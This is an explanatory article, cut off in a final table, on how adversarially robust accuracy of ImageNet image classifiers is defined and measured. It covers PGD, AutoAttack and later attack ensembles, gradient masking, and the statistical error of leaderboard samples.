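# Adversarially robust accuracy on ImageNet: how it is measured and how the records have risen

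## What robust accuracy on ImageNet measures

ImageNet-1K is a collection of photographs that computer-vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its 1,000 classes include very different things, such as goldfish and fire engines, as well as similar ones, such as breeds of terrier. Published scores are nearly always measured on the validation images. The usual score is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct label. An ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network commonly used for comparison, reaches about 76 percent.

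Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter them within a stated limit. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and the change, often too small to see, is chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an attacker who could change each colour value of every pixel by at most 2 steps on the 0–255 scale cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.0 percent to about 0.05 percent. Most ImageNet work now uses a limit of 4 steps. At that limit, the ResNet-50 models hardened against attack in 2019 and 2020 kept roughly 30 to 36 percent accuracy under the attacks of the time. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0 percent for a model with one billion parameters.

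A robust accuracy score is hard to interpret without its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and how far each image may change. The ImageNet scores are measured against a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and all its weights. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, contrast this with a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the model and cannot send it queries. One of their hardened models kept 36.5 percent accuracy against black-box attacks but only 3.9 percent against white-box ones.

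### The definition, and why attacks only approximate it

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, count an image in the model's favour only if no permitted change produces a wrong answer. As a formula:

$$
\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\Big)
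$$

Here *n* is the number of images, *x* an image written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier's score for each class *c*, and δ the change to the image, whose size in some norm *p* may not exceed ε. The altered image's values must also stay between 0 and 1. The indicator **1** equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ may be zero, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows. It also requires the correct label, so a classifier that labelled every image "goldfish" would have a robust accuracy of 0.1 percent, even though no attack could change its answer.

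The trouble lies in the word "every". If each colour value may move by up to 4 steps either way, it has up to nine possible settings, and an image of the usual input size has 150,528 values. Nobody can try them all, so evaluators search. The basic search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random permitted change and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each colour value the direction in which a small move makes the correct label less likely. It then moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, cuts back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

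$$
\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y))\big)
$$

PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size ε, so it needs less compute but is a much weaker attack. Evaluators often run PGD several times from different random starts, because the loss surface has many local peaks and a single run may end on a low one.

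If PGD finds a permitted change that fools the classifier, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the image counts as robust, even though the search may have missed a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving for each image that no permitted change can fool the classifier, but this bound is usually far below the accuracy measured with attacks.

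The gap is measurable on toy problems. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed exact robust accuracy by mixed-integer programming. With a limit of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, one network had 97.66 percent accuracy under PGD and an exact robust accuracy of 96.7 percent. The small difference is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the exact computation was too large to finish at a limit of 0.3, or for networks on any dataset bigger than MNIST.

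On ImageNet, weak attacks have sometimes accounted for nearly all of a defence's reported robust accuracy. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9 percent for their training method, adversarial logit pairing, using attacks of at most 10 steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps at the same perturbation limit and got 0.6 percent. (The developers replied that their figures came from unreleased models, so the two numbers may not describe the same network.) The loss surface was bumpy, and the longer attack succeeded where a short one stalled. Such gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial images exist, was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine uncertified white-box defences from one machine-learning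 conference and found that seven relied on it. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, was developed in response and is now the standard test.

The same search also supplies the main defence. Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at each step and fits the network to the altered versions. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat attack and defence as two halves of one problem, with θ standing for the network's weights:

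$$
\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)
$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. With *K* attack steps, adversarial training takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation as normal training, which is why only a few groups could do it on ImageNet before 2019.

### Cubes, balls and diamonds

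The norm in these formulas determines what kind of change the attacker may make. An input of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the limit defines a region around that point.

An L-infinity limit bounds the largest change to any single value. Each value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the allowed changes form a cube. An L2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), so the allowed changes form a ball. An L1 limit bounds the sum of the absolute changes, so the allowed changes form a diamond with long points along the axes, where the attacker concentrates the whole change on a few values.

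In so many dimensions the corners of a cube lie very far from its centre. Take a change of exactly 4/255, about 0.0157, in every value. Its L2 length is 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1, and its L1 length is 0.0157 × 150,528, or about 2,361. The usual test budgets, which Wang and colleagues also use, are 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. So a change that is legal under the L-infinity limit can overshoot the L2 budget threefold and the L1 budget more than thirtyfold. It does not follow that the cube contains the other two regions. An L2 budget of 2 lets an attacker flip four values from black to white, each a change of 255 steps. Simple arithmetic gives the extremes for all three:

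| Limit | Largest possible change in one value | Largest possible L2 length | Largest possible L1 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| L2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 776 |
| L1, 75 | 1 | 8.7 | 75 |

Each region includes changes that the other two exclude, so a score under one limit does not imply any particular score under another. Some papers still convert between norms. Shafahi and colleagues call an L2 radius of 3 roughly equivalent to an L-infinity limit of 2/255, and 3 is about the distance from the centre of the L-infinity cube to its corners. But a ball of that radius also includes changes that the cube excludes, such as nine values flipped from black to white. At best, then, robustness under the L2 limit implies robustness under the L-infinity limit, but not the reverse.

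### How 4/255 became the ImageNet limit

The first ImageNet experiments allowed larger perturbations but set the attacker a harder goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and produced models that resisted single-step attacks but not iterated ones. Kannan and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 16/255 and used targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for a particular wrong class, such as a random one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Following Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, they argued that an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two very similar dog breeds, a mistake that hardly matters.

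Engstrom and colleagues argued that resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defence, because it is harder for an attacker to produce a chosen label than any wrong one. Later results support this. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used targeted attacks and reported 55.7 percent accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6 percent under 2,000. When Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran an untargeted attack at 16/255 on a published network of the same design, its accuracy fell to 7.5 percent.

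Qin and colleagues tested three training methods at both limits on 1,000 images, and their results explain fairly well why the small limit came to be used with the untargeted attack. At 16/255, the untargeted attack reduced all three methods to scores between 6.1 and 7.5 percent. At 4/255, the random-target attack was too weak to be useful, since it produced the chosen label at most 0.5 percent of the time against any method. The untargeted attack at 4/255 did separate the methods, with scores from 38.9 to 47.0 percent. Qin and colleagues also looked at the attacked images and argued that 16/255 was too large, because parts of objects from other classes had become visible and people are not supposed to notice an adversarial change.

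Shafahi and colleagues had moved to untargeted attacks a few months earlier, and believed they were the first to train an ImageNet model to resist them. They said they chose smaller limits because untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, and made 2/255 their main setting, with 4/255 for further comparisons. Other papers continued to use different settings. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* still used random targets and a 16/255 baseline in October 2019. Wong and colleagues reported both 2/255 and 4/255, and *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) used 2/255, citing earlier untargeted work for the choice. RobustBench then fixed 4/255 for its ImageNet leaderboard, and later record claims, including that of Wang and colleagues, follow its protocol.

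Robust accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation limit chosen. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained and tested with the same method at three limits. Its accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 48.3 percent at 2/255, 33.1 percent at 4/255 and 12.9 percent at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 68.4 to 52.1 percent as the limit rose.

The standard limit on CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, twice the ImageNet limit. Croce and colleagues take both limits from earlier literature rather than deriving them, on the understanding that no permitted change should alter the true label. Two differences between the datasets make a smaller limit on ImageNet plausible. First, a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, one forty-ninth as many as an ImageNet input, and an attacker who can combine many tiny changes needs less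 from each when there are more of them. Second, the CIFAR-10 classes are coarse, such as deer and trucks, whereas ImageNet has separate classes for breeds of dog. Neither difference explains a factor of exactly two. Limits on other datasets vary even more. Kannan and colleagues used 12/255 on photographs of house numbers and 76.5/255 on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white.

### What the number leaves out

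Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they bounded the norm because it makes a convenient benchmark, and that real attackers would probably do something else. The standard example is a printed patch. A sticker covering 5 percent of the picture alters about 7,500 colour values, each by up to the full 255 steps, so it falls far outside all three regions in the table above. A rotation of a few degrees, which a person would barely notice, also falls outside them because every sharp edge lands on new pixels. Colour shifts can exceed the limit too. A score at 4/255 also does not determine the score at 6/255 or 8/255, where the same model may stay accurate or lose most of its accuracy.

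Robustness to fog, blur, sensor noise and other natural corruptions is measured differently. RobustBench scores models on separate leaderboards by their average accuracy over types and severities of corruption. These corruptions are plainly visible, and no attacker searches for the worst case.

Robust accuracy also counts all errors equally, whether a model confuses two dog breeds or mistakes a dog for a fire engine. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the best method's accuracy fell from 72.7 percent on clean images to 47.0 percent under untargeted attack at 4/255, while attacks towards a random class succeeded 0.4 percent of the time. Much of the loss probably consists of confusions between similar classes.

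Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". This seems right, because if a change of 4 steps can fool a classifier, it is not robust in any broader sense either. Croce and colleagues add that such robustness has uses outside security. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers for twelve other datasets on features from ImageNet networks. Adversarially trained networks matched or beat standard ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks reached 95.5 percent accuracy, against 81.3 percent for the standard ones.

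## How AutoAttack produces the score

Whoever runs PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss to maximise. A poor choice raises the measured robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks with the same settings on every model and dataset. The attacks are APGD on the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD on a loss that Croce and Hein devised, targeted FAB, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

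### APGD and its step-size rule

Croce and Hein blame part of PGD's unreliability on its fixed step size. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, so running PGD longer helped little. Extremely small steps avoided the plateau but gave no better results.

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and shrinks them when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each update adds 75 percent of the new move to 25 percent of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from swinging back and forth too much.

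At preset checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, the length AutoAttack uses, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75 percent of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

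After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best point it has found. The long first interval leaves time to explore the whole permitted region, and the later, shorter intervals allow finer adjustments. On ImageNet at 4/255, the step size starts at 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, the last updates use a step of one sixteenth of a level.

### Two losses, and why one needs a denominator

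The first attack in the set is a single untargeted run of APGD on cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training. With *z* for the class scores (the logits) and *y* for the correct class, the loss is

$$
\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}
$$

Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$
\nabla \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i
$$

where *p* stands for the probabilities that the model computes from its scores. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero. Up to a point that does no harm, because the L-infinity versions of PGD and APGD use only the sign of the gradient. But suppose the correct class leads every other class by 110. Each wrong class then has a probability of at most e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any positive number that single-precision arithmetic can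 hold. The computer stores zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

A defence can make the gradient vanish by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was useless against it. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robust accuracy.

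The second attack therefore uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}
$$

The subscripts π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on rank the classes from highest to lowest score. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the gap between the first and third scores. Adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them all by a constant therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give a loss of −0.4, and so do scores of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and turns positive once it is wrong. The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the numerator, so extreme rescaling can still defeat it.

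AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with *t* for the class that the attacker tries to produce:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}
$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked class. With the old one, the numerator and denominator would be identical in that case, so the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did.

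The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unmodified image, running 100 iterations for each. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999, so an image that withstands all nine runs may still have an adversarial example in a lower-ranked class. Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet would take 111 times as much computation.

### FAB and Square Attack

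FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within the limit. FAB succeeds if the change it finds is within the limit. At each iteration, it chooses its next step by treating the boundary between two classes as flat. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version on nine classes, again with 100 iterations each.

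Square Attack is a black-box attack and needs no gradients. It alters square regions of the image at random, reads the model's scores, and keeps a change if it improves the attack's loss. AutoAttack runs it once per image, with up to 5,000 queries.

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the passes through the network that each attack needs. A pass is one evaluation of the image or one gradient calculation. The last column below gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured when they ran each attack alone on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. The model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the public Robustness code library, had a clean accuracy of 63.4 percent.

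| Attack | Uses gradients | Target classes | Passes per image | Robust accuracy, attack alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | yes | none | 200 | 31.0 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | yes | 9 | 1,800 | 27.7 |
| FAB, targeted | yes | 9 | 2,727 | 28.4 |
| Square Attack | no | none | 5,000 | 46.8 |
| All four together | | | 9,727 | 27.6 |

### A batch of 100 images

AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. An image counts as a failure of the model if any attack succeeds on it. The order of the attacks therefore affects the amount of computation much more than the score.

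The separate results for the ResNet-50 are detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence for a typical batch of 100 images, rounded to whole images:

1. The model mislabels 37 images before any attack. They count as failures and need no further work.
2. APGD on cross-entropy runs on the other 63 and fools the model on 32 of them.
3. Targeted APGD runs on the remaining 31 and fools the model on 3 more.
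4. FAB runs on the remaining 28 and finds nothing.
5. Square Attack runs on the same 28 and also finds nothing.

The robust accuracy is 28 percent. By itself, Square Attack would have fooled the model on about 17 of the 63 images, but it adds no successes in this sequence because the gradient attacks have already fooled the model on those images. On the full 1,000 images, FAB and Square Attack together added at most one success to those of targeted APGD.

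The batch requires at most about 285,000 passes, and the 28 robust images account for about 96 percent of them because only they go through all four attacks in full. Square Attack uses about half of the total. Testing therefore takes more computation as models become more robust.

### Why PGD alone gives a higher score

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists PGD and AutoAttack scores for four adversarially trained models on the same random sample of 1,000 validation images. The scores came from ARES, the collection that supplied some of the models, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed them. The PGD attack took 100 steps, and the limit was 4/255.

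| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 1.6 |

PGD overstates every model's score, but by varying amounts, so subtracting a fixed number can't convert a PGD score into an AutoAttack score. It also understates the differences between models. Swin-L leads ResNet-101 by 17.4 points under PGD and by 20.1 under AutoAttack. PGD-20, which many training papers report, has the same weaknesses and runs only a fifth as many iterations.

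Most of the overstatement seems to come from the lack of targets, not the step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the ResNet-50 from the Robustness library with 100 iterations, five restarts and three different step sizes. The model kept between 31.4 and 34.0 percent accuracy, depending on the step size. APGD with the same loss and budget lowered accuracy to 30.9 percent. APGD on the DLR loss left 32.0 percent without targets, but 27.7 percent with nine targets.

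A likely explanation is that an untargeted search heads for whichever wrong class looks closest at the start and may stall on the way, even when it could have reached another class. Restarts help less if most of them lead towards the same class. Targeted runs direct the search towards nine different classes. They also use more computation than five restarts (900 iterations against 500), so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of targeting.

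### How gradient masking defeats parts of the set

Gradient masking can take several forms, and each disables different attacks. Three CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests show this, with the ImageNet ResNet-50 for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
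| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with very large scores | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 with a modified training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The ResNet-18 is the network with vanishing gradients described above. The cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples for it, while the DLR loss and FAB work normally. The ResNet-110 is more extreme. Its robust accuracy is zero, but an evaluator who used cross-entropy alone would report 89 percent.

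The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide to the effect of a slightly larger change. FAB fails completely against it, both versions of APGD work to some extent, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, works best. The four attacks combined reduced accuracy to 18.50 percent, but this still overestimated the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0 percent.

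An evaluator can treat these patterns as warnings. Square Attack is by far the weakest of the four attacks on an ordinary adversarially trained model. If it does better than the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, and the AutoAttack score may be too high. A large gap between the two APGD scores is a sign of vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein also noticed that in some of their PGD runs, the very large step size of 2ε worked better than smaller ones. In those cases the attack was effectively a random search, and the defence had probably distorted the loss surface. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, that step size was the least effective of the three, so none of these signs appears there.

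Defences that add randomness need a different version of the test because they can label the same image differently each time. For these defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations at each APGD step and measured the effect of each Square Attack change as an average over 20 evaluations. They left out FAB because its results lie so close to the class boundary that a small random variation undoes them.

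Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein still recommend it only as a minimal test for new defences. Its settings are public and fixed, so a developer can, deliberately or not, build a defence that defeats only these four attacks.

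### Stronger general attacks since 2020

Later researchers have looked for combinations of attacks that find more adversarial examples than AutoAttack without adapting to each model. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an algorithm, AutoAE, to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and running time that bring the most new successes per iteration. It stops when no addition helps or when the set would exceed 1,000 iterations. For L-infinity limits, the candidates were APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on DLR, FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack and MultiTargeted, which tries several target classes.

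This greedy procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best success rate possible with the same number of iterations on the model and images used to build the set. The guarantee does not cover other models, so tests on those models matter more. Liu and colleagues built their L-infinity set on a single CIFAR-10 model, which then ranked 49th on its leaderboard, and applied it unchanged to the five best ImageNet models on RobustBench as of January 2022. All scores in the table are percentages at 4/255.

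| Model | AutoAttack, 5,000 images | AutoAE, 5,000 images | Difference (points) | AutoAE, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14 | 37.96 | 0.18 | 37.51 |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 34.96 | 34.36 | 0.60 | 34.51 |
| Robustness library, ResNet-50 | 29.22 | 28.86 | 0.36 | 28.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 26.24 | 24.80 | 1.44 | 24.42 |
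| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 25.32 | 25.00 | 0.32 | 24.68 |

On the best model, the improvement is nine images out of 5,000. The largest drop, 72 images, is for the network that Wong and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which takes little compute. That kind of training may leave a rougher loss surface, on which AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples, but one model is weak evidence. The drop is large enough to move this network from above the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack to below it under AutoAE, on both the small image set and the full one.

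Liu and colleagues also built a set of attacks specifically for the best CIFAR-10 model of the time and reported 46.3 percent robust accuracy, where AutoAttack had found 66.58 percent. The set contains only MultiTargeted, APGD on cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner and FAB, each with at most 250 iterations. Their general-purpose set, drawn from the same candidates, had given 66.53 percent on the same model. The lower figure would matter a great deal if it were right, but a different mix of these attacks seems unlikely to break another 20 percent of the images, so the figure needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

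Melamed and colleagues went after the 990 neglected classes instead. Their attack, MALT, keeps APGD with the targeted DLR loss and changes only the choice of targets. AutoAttack picks the classes with the highest scores, but a high score does not make a class easy to reach. What counts is also how quickly the gap closes as the image changes. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, estimates for each the distance to its boundary with the current class ℓ, and attacks the nine nearest:

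$$
d_j=\frac{z_\ell-z_j}{\|\nabla z_\ell-\nabla z_j\|}
$$

Suppose one class trails by 2 points and the gap closes at 1 point per unit of change, while another trails by 6 points and the gap closes at 6 per unit. Reaching the first class takes 2 units of change, but reaching the second takes only 1, even though its score is lower. If the scores were linear functions of the image, this rule would find the class with the smallest adversarial change in the L2 norm. The rule is a heuristic because neural networks are not linear and the ImageNet test uses the L-infinity norm. It still finds examples that AutoAttack misses. In two of the cases that Melamed and colleagues illustrate, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

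Such cases are rare, however. On five leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, MALT gave these robust accuracies, in percent:

| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90 | 59.84 | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88 | 58.82 | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified input stage | 57.96 | 57.94 | 0.02 |
| Swin-B | 56.56 | 56.54 | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-B with a modified input stage | 56.52 | 56.48 | 0.04 |

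With 5,000 test images, each difference is one to three images. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, with about a fifth of the computation (1,900 passes against 9,727). So for these models, APGD with better-chosen targets made FAB and Square Attack unnecessary. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 left the Swin-L score at 59.84 percent, which suggests that choosing targets better would lower the score little further.

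### How large the remaining overestimate is

For ImageNet models with ordinary multi-step adversarial training, AutoAttack probably overstates robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point. AutoAE lowered four such scores by 0.18 to 0.60 points and MALT lowered five by at most 0.06, which is less than the sampling error of a 5,000-image test. The error also appears small for one CIFAR-10 model, whose developers reported 52.81 percent robust accuracy using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. AutoAttack, which takes much less computation, came within 0.03 points of that.

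These comparisons share a weakness because AutoAE and MALT rely mainly on the same kind of gradient search as AutoAttack. All three would miss an adversarial example that such a search cannot reach. The small gap between PGD and exact robust accuracy on MNIST is only a rough guide to what they might miss on an ImageNet model.

Attention layers do not seem to add to the problem. MALT gained no more on the two Swin models, which are transformers, than on the three ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional. In Reznik and colleagues' figures, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was also the same for Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. If attention hid adversarial examples from weak attacks in particular, the gap would probably be wider for Swin-L. The numerical effects on record for these models are small. Melamed and colleagues' AutoAttack scores differ slightly from the leaderboard's, which they attribute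 to newer versions of the software libraries. A gain of 0.02 points is therefore meaningful only if both attacks ran on the same installation.

The estimate of a few tenths does not apply to models with extra components designed to resist attack. An adaptive attack may lower their scores much further. A well-known example is MeanSparse, a modification of already trained networks, whose leaderboard score had to be corrected.

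## Image samples, input resolution and statistical error

AutoAttack's probable error of a few tenths of a point is smaller than the error that comes from testing on a sample of images. Few groups have the computing resources to attack all 50,000 validation images, so the two main ImageNet benchmarks use subsets. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random for RobustBench and published their identifiers, so every model on the leaderboard is tested on the same images. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, drew 1,000 for ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 models. They say they did so to limit computation, and they needed more of it per image because they searched for the smallest change that fools each model instead of testing at a single size limit.

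Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 in 1.6 hours for the 5,000 images, using one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. This is close to the shortest time to expect, because the network is small and withstands attack on only a quarter of the images. A ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem (a few small convolutions at the input) needs about nine times as many operations per pass. It is also more robust, so more than twice as many images complete all four attacks. Scaling up the ResNet-18 time gives roughly 30 hours for the 5,000 images on the same processor, and about 13 days for the full validation set.

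### The margin of error

For a model that withstands attack on a share *p* of all images of this kind, a random sample of *n* images gives a score with the standard error

$$
\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. At 60 percent robust accuracy, that is ±1.4 points for 5,000 images, ±3.0 points for 1,000 and ±0.4 points for the full 50,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images and four times as much computation. The interval covers only the error from sampling images at random. It does not account for adversarial examples that the attack missed or for mislabelled photographs, which a larger sample would contain in the same proportion.

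All ten adversarially trained models with scores on both benchmarks did better on the ARES-Bench images. The table gives their robust accuracy, in percent, under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | RobustBench, 5,000 images | ARES-Bench, 1,000 images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.56 | 62.3 | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 60.1 | 1.6 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 57.3 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82 | 56.8 | 1.0 |
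| XCiT-L12 | 47.60 | 49.6 | 2.0 |
| XCiT-M12 | 45.24 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 41.78 | 43.1 | 1.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman and colleagues) | 38.14 | 41.7 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 34.96 | 36.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 (Robustness library) | 29.22 | 30.9 | 1.7 |

Ten differences in the same direction would be very unlikely if the models' errors were independent, but the models share their test images, so an easy sample raises all the scores together. The clean accuracies suggest that this sample was easy. Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the full validation set, and 17 of their 19 adversarially trained models did better on the 1,000 images, with an average gain of 0.8 points over all 19. Reznik and colleagues checked the scores of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L using weights loaded through RobustBench, so a difference between the networks is unlikely to explain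 the score differences for those two models.

Swin-L ranks second on the RobustBench leaderboard's own images, although its 62.3 percent on a different set of images would put it well ahead of the first entry, which has 59.68 percent.

The RobustBench sample appears more typical. In the AutoAE tests, four of the five models scored higher on the sample's 5,000 images than on all 50,000, but the average difference was about 0.2 points and the largest was 0.45.

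### Six images between first and second place

The first two entries in the May 2026 copy of the leaderboard from Croce and colleagues are both Swin-L networks. The first, trained with a method called MIMIR, has a robust accuracy of 59.68 percent (2,984 images), and the second, from ARES-Bench, has 59.56 percent (2,978 images). Their separate 95 percent intervals, 58.3 to 61.0 and 58.2 to 60.9, overlap almost completely.

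Overlapping intervals are a poor test here, because they treat the two scores as if they came from different photographs. An easy sample raises both scores without changing the gap between them. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking only at the images on which the models disagree. If the first model alone withstands attack on *b* images and the second alone on *c*, then

$$
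\text{lead}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{lead}}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}
$$

The fewer disagreements there are, the smaller the lead that counts as evidence. For 5,000 images, the formula gives these approximate thresholds at the usual 5 percent significance level:

| Images on which the models disagree | Lead needed (images) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
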